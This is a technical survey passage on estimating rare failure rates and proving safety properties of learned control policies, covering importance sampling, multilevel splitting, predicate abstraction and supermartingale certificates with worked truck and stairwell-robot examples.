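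Guarantees can also fail when conditions fall outside the range used for calibration. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a method that lets a robot policy decline to act when the risk seems too high, with a 5% limit on violations. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and no more than 4.4% under three other conditions, such as a different set of objects. It rose to 8.7% when the noise exceeded the calibrated range. The paper recommends calibrating with a slightly wider range of noise than the system is likely to encounter.

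Updating the policy changes the distribution too, because a new policy visits different states even in the same environment. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a guarantee from one version to the next by adding a safety margin based on a limit on how much the update can change the result from any start state. For a large neural network, such a limit may be unavailable or too loose to help. The tester then has to collect new runs for each version that might be deployed.

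## Estimating the rate of rare failures

Suppose a truck at speed 1 has five free cells ahead and brakes at every step. Each attempt fails with probability 0.1, and the truck moves one cell after each failed attempt. It runs off the end only if six attempts in a row fail, which has probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

To estimate this rate by plain sampling with a standard error of 10% of its value, a tester needs about 100 failures and therefore about 100 million runs. Simple arithmetic gives the failure rate for the truck, but not for a learned policy in a complicated simulator. The methods below make failures more common in the tests and then correct the estimate to account for this.

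### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling draws runs from a distribution q that favours failures. Each failing run x then counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x), its true probability divided by its sampling probability. Safe runs count as zero. With I(x) = 1 for a failing run and 0 for a safe one, the estimate from n runs is

μ̂ = (1/n) × [w(x₁)I(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)I(xₙ)].

A failing run x turns up with probability q(x) and contributes p(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes p(x). Adding this up over all failing runs gives the true failure rate μ. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that q gives some probability to every failing run that can really happen. Its variance is

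Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × [Σ p(x)²/q(x) − μ²],

where the sum covers all failing runs.

If the tester raises the probability of a brake failure to 0.5, one run in 64 fails. Each failed run has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. The expected estimate is therefore 0.000064/64, or one in a million, which equals the true failure rate μ. The variance per run is 63μ², so a standard error of 10% of μ requires 63/0.1² = 6,300 runs.

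| Sampled probability of a brake failure | Share of runs that fail | Weight of a failing run | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the true value) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 million |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,372 | 0.00137 | 137,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 64 | 0.000064 | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.0000019 | 88 |

More bias helps in every row, but only because the truck has a single way to fail. From (6, 3), with six free cells and speed 3, it can overrun in several ways, and the true rate is 3.7%. If the tester samples brake failures there with probability 0.999, there is a 74% chance that the first 100 runs all consist of three failed attempts in a row. These runs miss ways to overrun that are more likely without the bias, such as two failed attempts followed by a successful one. Each run has a weight of about 0.001, so the estimate is 0.1%, and the standard error calculated from these identical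 results is zero.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two effects. If a share r of the sampled runs fail, the variance per run, divided by μ², is

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r.

The first term is large when failures are still scarce. The second depends on χ², which measures how much the mix of failures in the sample differs from the real mix. It is zero for the truck at speed 1, where (1 − r)/r gives the 63 above.

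The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows that the policy's and simulator's probabilities cancel out of this product, so the tester needs to know only the probabilities of the disturbances. But small differences compound over a long run, as they do in MDPFuzz's densities. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 190 million.

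Estimates of rare failure rates are also very sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If the brakes fail 12% of the time instead of 10%, the truck overruns three times as often. With the wet brakes from the earlier example, the rate is 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or 0.3%, more than 3,000 times the original estimate.

### The cross-entropy method

For most policies, the tester does not know which disturbances to make more likely. The cross-entropy method learns this from the runs, using a score for how close each run came to failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* applied it to self-driving policies in 2018. The steps are:

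1. Choose a family of sampling distributions with adjustable parameters, and start from the true distribution.
2. Draw a batch of runs and score them.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the top few runs reach. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) usually takes the top 1% to 20%.
4. Refit the parameters to make those top runs as likely as possible, counting each run by its weight p(x)/q(x).
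5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches actual failure.
6. Fix the distribution, draw new runs from it and calculate the weighted estimate.

For the truck at speed 1, the score can be the number of failed braking attempts, and the only parameter is the sampled probability of a brake failure. With large batches and the top 10% of runs, this probability rises from 0.1 to 0.53, then to 0.76, and then to 1. At 1, every run fails with a weight of exactly one in a million, so a single run gives the right answer. From (6, 3), the method would settle at about 0.59, which still allows runs to overrun in different ways.

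The refit is meant to minimize the difference between the sampling distribution and the true distribution of failures. A poor score slows the search or misdirects it, but does not by itself bias the estimate. The final estimate is unbiased if the tester draws new runs after fixing the distribution, calculates their weights correctly, and gives every possible failing run a nonzero probability under the new distribution. Keeping parameters strictly between 0 and 1 is a safe way to meet the last condition.

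### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities alone and copies promising runs instead. The tester defines levels on the way to failure, such as four, three and two free cells left. The failure rate is then a product of larger probabilities:

μ = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level).

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the version with fixed levels:

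1. Start a batch of runs, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends.
2. Record the share that reached the level, and save the full state of the simulator for each of those runs.
3. Start a new batch from the saved states, with new random numbers.
4. Repeat for each level until runs reach failure, and multiply the recorded shares.

The truck at speed 1 has six natural levels, one for each failed attempt, and a tenth of the runs pass each. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes about 5,400 attempts per level, or 32,400 in total. Importance sampling at 0.5 needs fewer here, about 12,400 braking attempts over its 6,300 runs. Splitting is a better choice when the simulator's random events are hard to change or their probabilities are hard to calculate, because it needs no weights.

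In another version, each run that reaches a level continues as several copies. The population of runs dies out if there are too few copies and grows out of control if there are too many. If one run in ten reaches the next level, making ten copies of each run that does keeps the expected population constant, while making 20 doubles it at every level. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) summarizes a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and others that supports keeping the population stable.

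With fixed levels, the estimate is unbiased if every failing run passes through all the levels, the saved state contains everything that affects the rest of the run, and the copies continue with new random outcomes drawn from the true probabilities. If only the start state is random, all copies of a run are identical, so splitting provides no new information. Subset simulation avoids this by randomly changing the start states in a way that preserves their distribution.

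*Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, a 2025 paper on pricing financial derivatives, sets its levels during the estimate, using the scores of the current runs. It requires every failure to score at least as high as the final level. A cautious tester can instead choose the levels in a trial, then keep them fixed and estimate the failure rate from new runs.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

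Both methods need a score that rises as a run approaches failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had only a record of whether the agent failed. One of their agents drove a simulated car, and the other kept a simulated humanoid standing. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had taken fewer than 300,000. Collecting enough failures to fit a sampling distribution would have taken more episodes than the training did.

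Earlier versions of the agent had failed far more often, and the training process had already produced the data. The method works as follows:

1. During training, record each start condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from start condition x at a given stage.
3. Draw start conditions from the real distribution and keep each with probability √f(x), using the prediction for the final agent.
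4. Run the final agent from those it keeps, and weight each failure by the average of √f over the real distribution, divided by √f(x).

The method uses the square root because a start condition does not fully determine the outcome. Suppose the agent always fails from one start and fails 1% of the time from another that is equally common. The method tests the second start a tenth as often as the first, rather than a hundredth as often, which leaves enough runs to estimate the second start's contribution.

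| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up for finding a failure | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up for estimating the rate | 14 times | 34 times |

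The numbers of episodes needed to find a failure are medians over five agents. For estimating the failure rate, the target was to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. The speed-ups are much smaller for estimating the rate than for finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover all of an agent's weak spots, while finding a failure takes only one. Including the time to train the predictor, the method found failures 27 times as fast as random testing in driving and 61 times as fast with the humanoid.

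The key assumption is that weaker agents fail in similar places to the final one. The predictor has to estimate how dangerous each start is relative to the others, but not how much safer the final agent is, since multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the choice of tests unchanged. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. A simpler method, which replayed the exact starts that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one humanoid agent.

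In these two domains, the assumption held well enough for the estimates to match those from 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. Where the assumption might not hold, Uesato and colleagues suggested running random testing in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

### Newer work on learned policies

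Delecki and colleagues let the sampling distribution depend on the current state, so it can push a pendulum further left when it leans left and further right when it leans right. They compared this with plain sampling and with a cross-entropy method that used the same distribution in every state. Each method used 50,000 runs per estimate, with ten repetitions. The table gives the average and spread of the error relative to a reference estimate from ten million runs of plain sampling.

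| Problem | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1.96 | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.90 | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

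The pendulum's controller followed fixed rules, but the method treats it as a black box and would work the same way for a neural policy.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a learned policy for a four-legged robot. It trains a network to predict which terrain will make the robot fail, and uses the network to choose both training and test cases. From about 120,000 simulated runs per policy, it estimates that further training cut the failure rate from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy in the same number of runs. In the biased sample, the new policy succeeded in 681 runs that the original had failed, and failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. The overall failure rate does not show these new failures,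 which matter when deciding whether to replace a policy.

Using one network for both training and testing saves work, but the network's errors then affect both. If it misses some kind of terrain, the policy is rarely trained or tested on it.

Randomness can also come from the policy itself. Language models, for example, choose each word at random from a predicted distribution. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability of rare outputs for a fixed prompt by changing the model's weights to make the output more likely, then correcting for the change. The training signal does not have to capture the whole event. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, the signal can reward delete commands alone. Rewarding harmless deletions wastes some runs, but omitting one way the failure can happen can make the estimate far too low.

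For one family of outputs with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. Its precision was still modest. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small language model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. This is enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar policies.

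### Failures that the sampler never finds

Suppose the truck's steering can also lock just before it starts to brake, sending the truck off the side of the track in four runs per million. The true failure rate is now five per million. A tester who does not know about the steering fault makes 6,300 runs with the probability of brake failure set to 0.5 and everything else at its normal rate.

The steering has a 97.5% chance of never locking in these runs. If it never locks, the tester reports about one failure per million, with a standard error of about 10%, although the true rate is five times as high. If it locks once, that run has a weight of 1 and the estimate jumps to about 160 per million, 32 times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, as expected from the theory, but nearly every tester gets one that is too low and looks precise.

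If the tester learns that the steering can lock, they can easily improve the sampler by also raising the probability of a lock to 0.5, which gives a standard error of 10% in about 540 runs. Running a failure search such as adaptive stress testing before estimating the failure rate is therefore useful, because the tester can include each kind of failure it finds in the sampling distribution.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example of the same effect with two failures of similar probability. A disturbance follows a bell curve, and the system fails if the disturbance is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean or more than 4.04 below it. The obvious sampler centres the disturbances on the upper limit. In 1,000 runs, it almost certainly never reaches the lower limit, so it underestimates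 the failure rate by about 46%. The expected standard error for the upper failures alone is under 7%, so it would not reveal the underestimate.

This also happened in the pendulum experiment. The cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum in only one direction, so it sampled only one of the two ways to fall. Its ten estimates agreed closely, but all were about half the true rate. Plain sampling had a smaller average error, but its estimates varied too much for anyone to trust a single one.

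Splitting can miss failures in the same way. If the levels are based on free cells, a truck whose steering locks leaves the track before reaching the first level, so the product omits that failure. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and splitting can all underestimate a black-box system's failure rate without the usual checks detecting the error.

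### Checking an estimate

The most common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. A low value is a useful warning that the estimate may be imprecise. He et al. tested a real robot arm on putting a banana on a plate. Their 50 trials had an effective sample size of only 12.4, and the 95% interval for the improved policy's failure rate ran from 1.3% to 6.6%.

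A high effective sample size is much less informative. When the truck at (6, 3) produced 100 identical runs, the effective sample size was 100, the maximum, but the estimate was 37 times too low. The formula uses only the weights of runs that occurred. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) makes the same criticism of the sample variance. It shows that with too few runs, a poor sampler either finds no failures or estimates the probability of only a subset of them. The number of runs needed depends on how far the sampler is from the true distribution of failures, which the tester does not know.

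Repeating the estimate with different samplers can reveal a problem if the results disagree. The samplers should differ in their scores or starting points, because two that share a failure predictor are likely to miss the same failures. The tester should compare the failing runs as well as the estimated rates. If one sampler had found only left falls of the pendulum and another only right falls, their estimates would have been similar, but both would have been about half the true rate.

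A third check is to plant a failure with a known probability. The tester could make the truck's steering lock under a particular combination of conditions, then see whether the whole procedure, including the search for a sampler, estimates that probability correctly. The person choosing the sampler should not know what the planted failure is. Yang and colleagues similarly tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had estimated independently. Such a test can expose a bad method, but passing it shows only that the method works for failures like the planted ones.

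Adding ordinary runs to targeted tests limits the error when the targeting misses some failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) draws a share α of the tests from regions where failures are suspected and the rest from the true distribution, so no test's importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). In the paper's quadrotor simulation, the suspected region missed some of the failures, but the ordinary runs still covered them. With a million runs, the method gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The reference value for the failure rate was 1.37%.

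That guarantee requires many runs when failures are very rare. At 95% confidence, Dietrich and colleagues' formula adds at least 8.6/n to the estimate after n runs, however good the sampler is. Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes more than 8.6 million runs, whereas plain sampling needs three million without a failure. Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit from a region that is certain to contain every failure, provided that whenever some disturbances cause a failure, larger ones do too. A learned policy may break this assumption, for example by coping with a strong gust of wind but failing in a mild one.

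Without such an assumption, a tester can report two numbers. For the truck, the first would be the weighted estimate of one overrun per million from brake failures. The second would be an upper limit on the rate of all failures, which is about 30 per million after 100,000 ordinary runs without a failure. The gap between them is the risk that the known failures could leave unexplained.

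## Proving properties of a policy, and how proof compares with testing

Tests cover only the runs that a tester tries. A proof covers every run that a model allows, but there are three different claims it might establish:

- The network never gives a bad output on a stated set of inputs.
- No run of the policy from the stated start states enters the failure condition.
- The probability that a run enters the failure condition stays below a stated bound.

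The first claim concerns single decisions, so a tool can check it without a model of the environment. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must not choose to drive forward, for any sensor readings within the noise limits. Some tools search for an input that breaks the rule, and either return one or prove that none exists. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

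Other tools calculate limits on each output over the whole set of inputs, which is faster but sometimes inconclusive. Suppose an input x is between 0 and 1, the score for driving forward is x, and the score for turning is x + 0.5. Turning always scores higher, but the limits can't prove it, because the forward score ranges from 0 to 1 and the turning score from 0.5 to 1.5, and these ranges overlap. Splitting the range of x into quarters and calculating the limits for each one does prove it, because within each quarter the highest forward score is below the lowest turning score.

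A few tools try to map all the inputs on which a network breaks a rule, which would show a tester where to look. For a network in the aircraft task VCAS, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this region, while three approximate methods found about 90% of it in 0.3 to 13 seconds.

### Safe-looking decisions and unsafe runs

A policy can pass a check of single decisions and still fail. For example, the truck with perfect brakes might have a policy that brakes whenever there are two or fewer free cells ahead and otherwise holds its speed. A tool could prove that this policy always brakes near the end of the line. But from (6, 3), with six free cells and speed 3, the truck holds its speed and reaches (3, 3), then (0, 3). It first brakes there, slowing to speed 2, and moves two cells past the end.

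Conversely, if a policy breaks the rule only in states it never reaches, the check fails even though every run is safe.

Checking single decisions is enough if the tester knows a set of states that includes every start state, includes no failure, and that the policy cannot leave. For the truck, the natural candidate is the set of states where d is at least v(v − 1)/2. Most planning problems have no such simple formula for the safe states, so a program has to find a suitable set.

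### Policy predicate abstraction

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced a method that does this by grouping states. A predicate is a condition that is true or false in each state, such as "x is at least 8". States that agree on every predicate belong to the same group. In 2022 a person had to choose the predicates, but Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice. The full method works as follows:

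1. Group the states using a small initial set of predicates.
2. Ask a solver which steps the policy can take from one group to another.
3. Search for a path from a group that contains a start state to a group that contains a failure state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
4. If there is a path, look for a real run that follows it. If the policy would take that run, the policy is unsafe.
5. If the run found does not match the policy's decisions, or no such run exists, treat the path as spurious. Add predicates to rule it out and return to step 2.

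For groups A and B and an action a, the solver in step 2 looks for a state s that meets four conditions:

s is in A, a is applicable in s, π(s) = a, and a can lead from s to a state in B.

The third condition takes the most computation to check. The solver represents the network as a list of constraints, and each neuron adds a choice between two cases, since it outputs either 0 or its input. If the outputs n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the scores of three actions, the policy chooses the second when n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃.

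Every step the policy can take also appears as a step between groups, so if no path between groups leads to failure, no run does either. A path between groups may lead to failure even when no run does, because it may join the beginning of one run to the end of another.

Bounded model checking is a more direct approach that checks a whole run in a single solver query, which must include a copy of the network for every step. In the 2022 experiments, on policies for six blocks, it reached runs of only four to six steps within the 12-hour limit.

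### A robot near a stairwell

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 9, and cells 8 and 9 are in a stairwell. "Forward" moves the robot two cells and "back" moves it one. The robot may start in any cell from 0 to 6, and its policy is as follows:

| Cell | 0 to 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Forward | Back | Forward |

The decision in cell 7 is clearly bad, but it matters only if the robot can get there.

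The first predicate, x ≥ 8, splits the cells into two groups, 0–7 and 8–9. The solver finds that the policy can move from the first group to the second, because it goes forward from cell 7. The program then looks for a real run with one forward move from a start cell into the stairwell. The only candidate starts in cell 6, where the policy goes back, so the path is spurious.

The path appeared because cells 6 and 7 are in the same group. The program adds the predicate x ≥ 7 to separate them, which gives three groups: cells 0–6, cell 7, and cells 8–9. To leave the first group, the robot would have to go forward from cell 5 or 6, but the policy moves it back from both. No path leads out of the first group, so the policy is safe.

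A path can also be spurious because of the environment. If the robot could start only in cells 0 to 2, no policy could take it to the stairwell in one move. The program would then work backwards. For x ≥ 8 to be true after a forward move, x ≥ 6 must be true before it, so the program would add x ≥ 6 as a predicate.

Each refinement separates at least two states that used to share a group. Since the number of states is finite, Vinzent and colleagues proved that the process always ends with either a proof or a failing run. In practice, it may run out of time first.

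### Run times for neural policies

In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues gave the program 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each of 27 policies. Every network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The program proved 14 policies safe, found a failing run for six and left seven undecided. These are the results for the better of the two refinement methods they compared:

| Domain | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
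|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Safe, 9 s | Safe, 13 s | Safe, 82 s |
| 4 blocks, with costs | Safe, 6 min | Safe, 10 min | Safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks | Safe, 4 min | Safe, 5 min | Safe, 1.6 h |
| 6 blocks, with costs | Safe, 40 min | Safe, 22 min | Undecided |
| 8 blocks | Safe, 8.1 h | Undecided | Undecided |
| 8 blocks, with costs | Unsafe, 3 min | Undecided | Undecided |
| 8-puzzle | Unsafe, 5 min | Safe, 11.1 h | Safe, 11.7 h |
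| 8-puzzle, with costs | Unsafe, 2.2 h | Undecided | Undecided |
| Transport | Unsafe, 1 s | Unsafe, 64 s | Unsafe, 1 s |

In the block problems, a state is a failure if too many blocks are on the table. In Transport, it is a failure if an overloaded truck is on a bridge. "With costs" means that the policy also takes into account variables that record what each move costs.

Run time depends on the size of the problem at least as much as on the size of the network. With 16 neurons per layer and no costs, going from four blocks to eight raised the run time from 9 seconds to 8.1 hours.

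The failing runs were only one to four steps long. For three of the six unsafe policies, the general-purpose model checker nuXmv found a failing run 10 to 100 times as fast as this method did, but it did not prove any policy safe.

These networks are also much simpler than many of the policies studied in testing research. The program accepts only fully connected networks with a fixed set of inputs, so it cannot check ASNets or graph neural networks. Vinzent and colleagues described support for graph networks as a major step for future work.

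### Tree ensembles and decision diagrams

The grouping method works for any kind of policy if a solver can answer the question in step 2. Jain and colleagues' policies were tree ensembles, so they used Veritas, a solver built for such models. In 2024, they proved an ensemble safe in several cases, sometimes within seconds, while the attempt to prove the same for the neural policy it imitated timed out after 12 hours.

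A proof for the ensemble does not apply to the neural policy, even if the two nearly always agree, so the user has to deploy the ensemble to benefit from the faster proof. One of Jain and colleagues' neural policies drove a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, into a wall, but the ensembles that imitated it were safe because they turned at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training.

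Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, represent sets of states with binary decision diagrams instead of predicates. These diagrams are graphs of yes-or-no questions with identical parts merged. Their program begins with all start states and repeatedly calculates every state the policy can reach in one more step. It stops when it finds a failure or no new states.

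In the corridor, the start set is cells 0–6. One step leads to cells 2–6, which are already in the set, so the policy is safe. The set contains only states that the policy can reach, so this method has no spurious paths to remove.

The main difficulty is to work out which action the ensemble chooses in each state. Schubert and Höller's best version does this only for the states the search has just reached. It settled 27 of 30 policies within 12 hours and 4 GB, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction, and it was often much faster:

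| Policy | Trees, maximum depth | Decision diagrams | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, with costs, boosted trees | 20, 8 | 138 s | 3,153 s |
| 6 blocks, with costs, random forest | 10, 10 | 12 s | 2,118 s |
| 8 blocks, boosted trees | 30, 8 | 1,459 s | 12,140 s |
| 8 blocks, with costs, random forest | 5, 6 | 10 s | Limit reached |
| 8 blocks, random forest | 30, 15 | Limit reached | Limit reached |
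| Transport, boosted trees | 10, 4 | 2 s | 1,075 s |

Another version, which computes all the policy's decisions before the search, settled the random forest for eight blocks in 72 to 83 minutes. It also settled a Transport policy that the other two methods could not settle. One policy for eight blocks remains unsettled, although the search showed that it has no failing run of up to 28 steps.

### Solving for the failure probability

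If the model gives a probability for every outcome, the policy and its environment form a Markov chain. Statistical model checking samples runs of this chain, but a program can also solve it exactly:

1. Apply the policy's action in each start state, add every possible outcome, and continue until no new states appear.
2. Set the failure probability F to 1 in failure states, and to 0 in states from which failure is impossible.
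3. For every other state, write the equation F(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × F(s′), where the sum covers all possible next states s′.
4. Solve the equations together.

The earlier calculation for the truck with unreliable brakes was a small case of this. Solving the equations together matters when a run can return to the same state. Suppose a robot next to a stairwell tries to get through a door. On each attempt, it has a 90% chance of getting through, a 9% chance of staying where it is and a 1% chance of falling. The probability F that it eventually falls satisfies F = 0.09 × F + 0.01, so F = 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. This result covers runs of any length and has no sampling error.

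The number of reachable states is usually the obstacle. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers on 32 combinations of policy and problem. Only one checker solved any of the 32, and it solved just one.

### Bounds from groups of states

Grouping states makes the model smaller but replaces exact probabilities with ranges. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies*, Bacci and Parker (2022) grouped states to analyse policies that choose their actions at random. They labelled each transition between groups with its lowest and highest possible probability, then used these ranges to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. Their earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used the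 model checker PRISM for a similar purpose.

These bounds can be loose. Suppose the chance of failing on the next step is 2% in some states of a group and 5% in others. The upper bound is calculated using 5% at every step, which gives a 40% chance of failure over ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the policy only ever visits the 2% states, the true chance is 18%. Splitting the group in two would tighten the bound but take more work.

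Vinzent and colleagues' 2026 method refines its groups automatically and covers runs of any length. Refinement is harder than in the worst-case version because one path to failure is not enough to disprove a bound on the probability of failure, such as 5%. The program must collect paths until their total probability exceeds 5%, then check that the policy can take all of them from the same start state. In eight of the 32 cases, it collected more than 10,000 paths.

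The program reached its target precision, a gap of at most five percentage points between its lower and upper limits, in 16 cases:

| Result | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Failure probability between 17% and 41%, to within five points | 6 |
| Failure probability of at least 95% | 10 |
| Target precision not reached within 12 hours and 4 GB | 16 |

In ten of the unfinished cases, the limits were still 10% and 100%. The lowest failure probability that the program narrowed to a small range was between 17% and 19%, for a policy with 64 neurons per layer and four blocks. That calculation took 2.1 hours. The experiments therefore do not show that the method can certify the low failure rates most operators would want. The probabilities are also for the worst start state, so they may be much higher than the average over start states in ordinary use.

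### Supermartingale certificates

Another kind of proof uses a function V that gives every state a danger score. V is a valid certificate, called a supermartingale, if it meets three conditions:

- V(s) is never negative.
- V(s) is at least 1 in every failure state.
- In every other state, the expected score after the policy's next step is no higher than the current one.

The probability of failure from a start state s₀ is then at most V(s₀). The expected score starts at V(s₀) and never rises, and every failing run ends with a score of at least 1. If the probability of failure were higher than V(s₀), the expected score would be too.

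For example, the truck brakes at speed 1 with d free cells ahead, and each braking attempt fails with probability 0.1. The score V is 0 once the truck has stopped, 1 once it has passed the end, and 0.1ᵈ⁺¹ otherwise. After one attempt, V is 0 with probability 0.9 and 0.1ᵈ with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 0.1 × 0.1ᵈ = 0.1ᵈ⁺¹, the same as before the attempt. With five free cells, the probability that the truck passes the end is therefore at most 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

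The certificate does not have to be exact. V = 0.2ᵈ⁺¹ also meets the conditions, since its expected score halves at each step, but it gives a weaker bound of 64 in a million.

Checking a certificate involves only one step at a time, but the bound holds for runs of any length. The hard part is finding V. For a complicated system, V is often a second neural network, and a tool then has to prove the third condition for every relevant state. Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates of this general kind shift the burden of verification without removing it. Vinzent and colleagues cite 2023 work by Žikelić and others that trains policies with formal guarantees for continuous systems with random disturbances, but it does not cover the discrete actions of most planning problems.

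Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for proofs about whole runs, so results from different methods are hard to compare. They consider scale the main bottleneck. Other open problems they list are rare failures over long runs, policies with memory, and policies built on transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### Unsafe in one run in a million

A worst-case analysis classifies the truck at speed 1 with five free cells as unsafe, although it fails only once in a million runs. As in the earlier example, the analysis gives the same result for a truck that accelerates off the end in every run.

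Vinzent and colleagues ran into this problem with Racetrack in 2022 and removed the slippery road from the model, because a crash is always possible if every action fails. In the block problems and the 8-puzzle, they kept the random failures but allowed any sequence of them. A proof of safety in those domains is therefore stronger than most users need, while an "unsafe" verdict may be based on a run that will almost never happen.

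If the tester knows the probabilities, a worst-case proof can still provide a bound on the failure probability. If the tester proves that the truck is safe as long as at most five braking attempts fail, the failure probability is at most the probability that six or more attempts fail. That probability is one in a million for the truck at speed 1, because the truck stops the first time its brakes work. But for a policy that brakes 20 times in each run, six or more attempts fail in 1.1% of runs, so the bound may be far above the true failure rate.

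Whether one failure in a million runs is acceptable depends on how often the system runs. A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day would have a failure about every 100 days.

### Testing and proof compared

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classifies falsification as a method that gives weaker guarantees than verification. The table compares testing in general with the two kinds of proof about whole runs.

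| | Testing | Worst-case proof | Proof of a probability bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A simulator or the real system | A formal model, and a policy that the solver can analyse | The same, plus the probability of each outcome |
| Meaning of a failing result | The policy failed in this run | The model allows a failing run, however unlikely | The failure probability is above the bound from at least one start state |
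| Meaning of a clean result | No failure in these runs. If they are a random sample of ordinary use, this also gives an upper limit on the failure rate | No run from the stated start states can fail | The failure probability is below the bound from every stated start state |
| False alarms | Unrealistic tests, and unavoidable failures reported as bugs | Runs that are possible in the model but not in reality | Probabilities that are too high in the model |
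| Misses | Any failure that the tests did not trigger | None within the model | None above the bound within the model |
| Cost | Grows with the number and length of runs | Seconds to many hours, with no result if time runs out | Often higher than for a worst-case proof |
| Scale so far | Any policy that can run, including driving policies in CARLA | Two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 30 trees | Two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with half the cases unfinished |

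Testing first makes sense because a failing run found in seconds saves hours of work on a proof that cannot succeed. Jain and colleagues did this in 2024, simulating their ensembles for the integer-valued domains from 10,000 random start states and discarding any that failed. Schubert and Höller's 30 policies come from this benchmark, and 28 of them are now known to be safe.

The other two are the undecided policy for eight blocks and a Transport policy that can fail after a single step. The simulations restricted the Transport policy to applicable actions, but Schubert and Höller's comparison did not. The tests may therefore have missed the failure, or they may have tested a different decision rule.

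### What a proof assumes

A proof about a policy holds only for the model it assumes. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that going forward occasionally moves the robot three cells instead of two. From cell 4 it can now reach cell 7, and its next move takes it into the stairwell. The proof was correct for a model in which going forward always moves the robot two cells, so it does not apply to this corridor.

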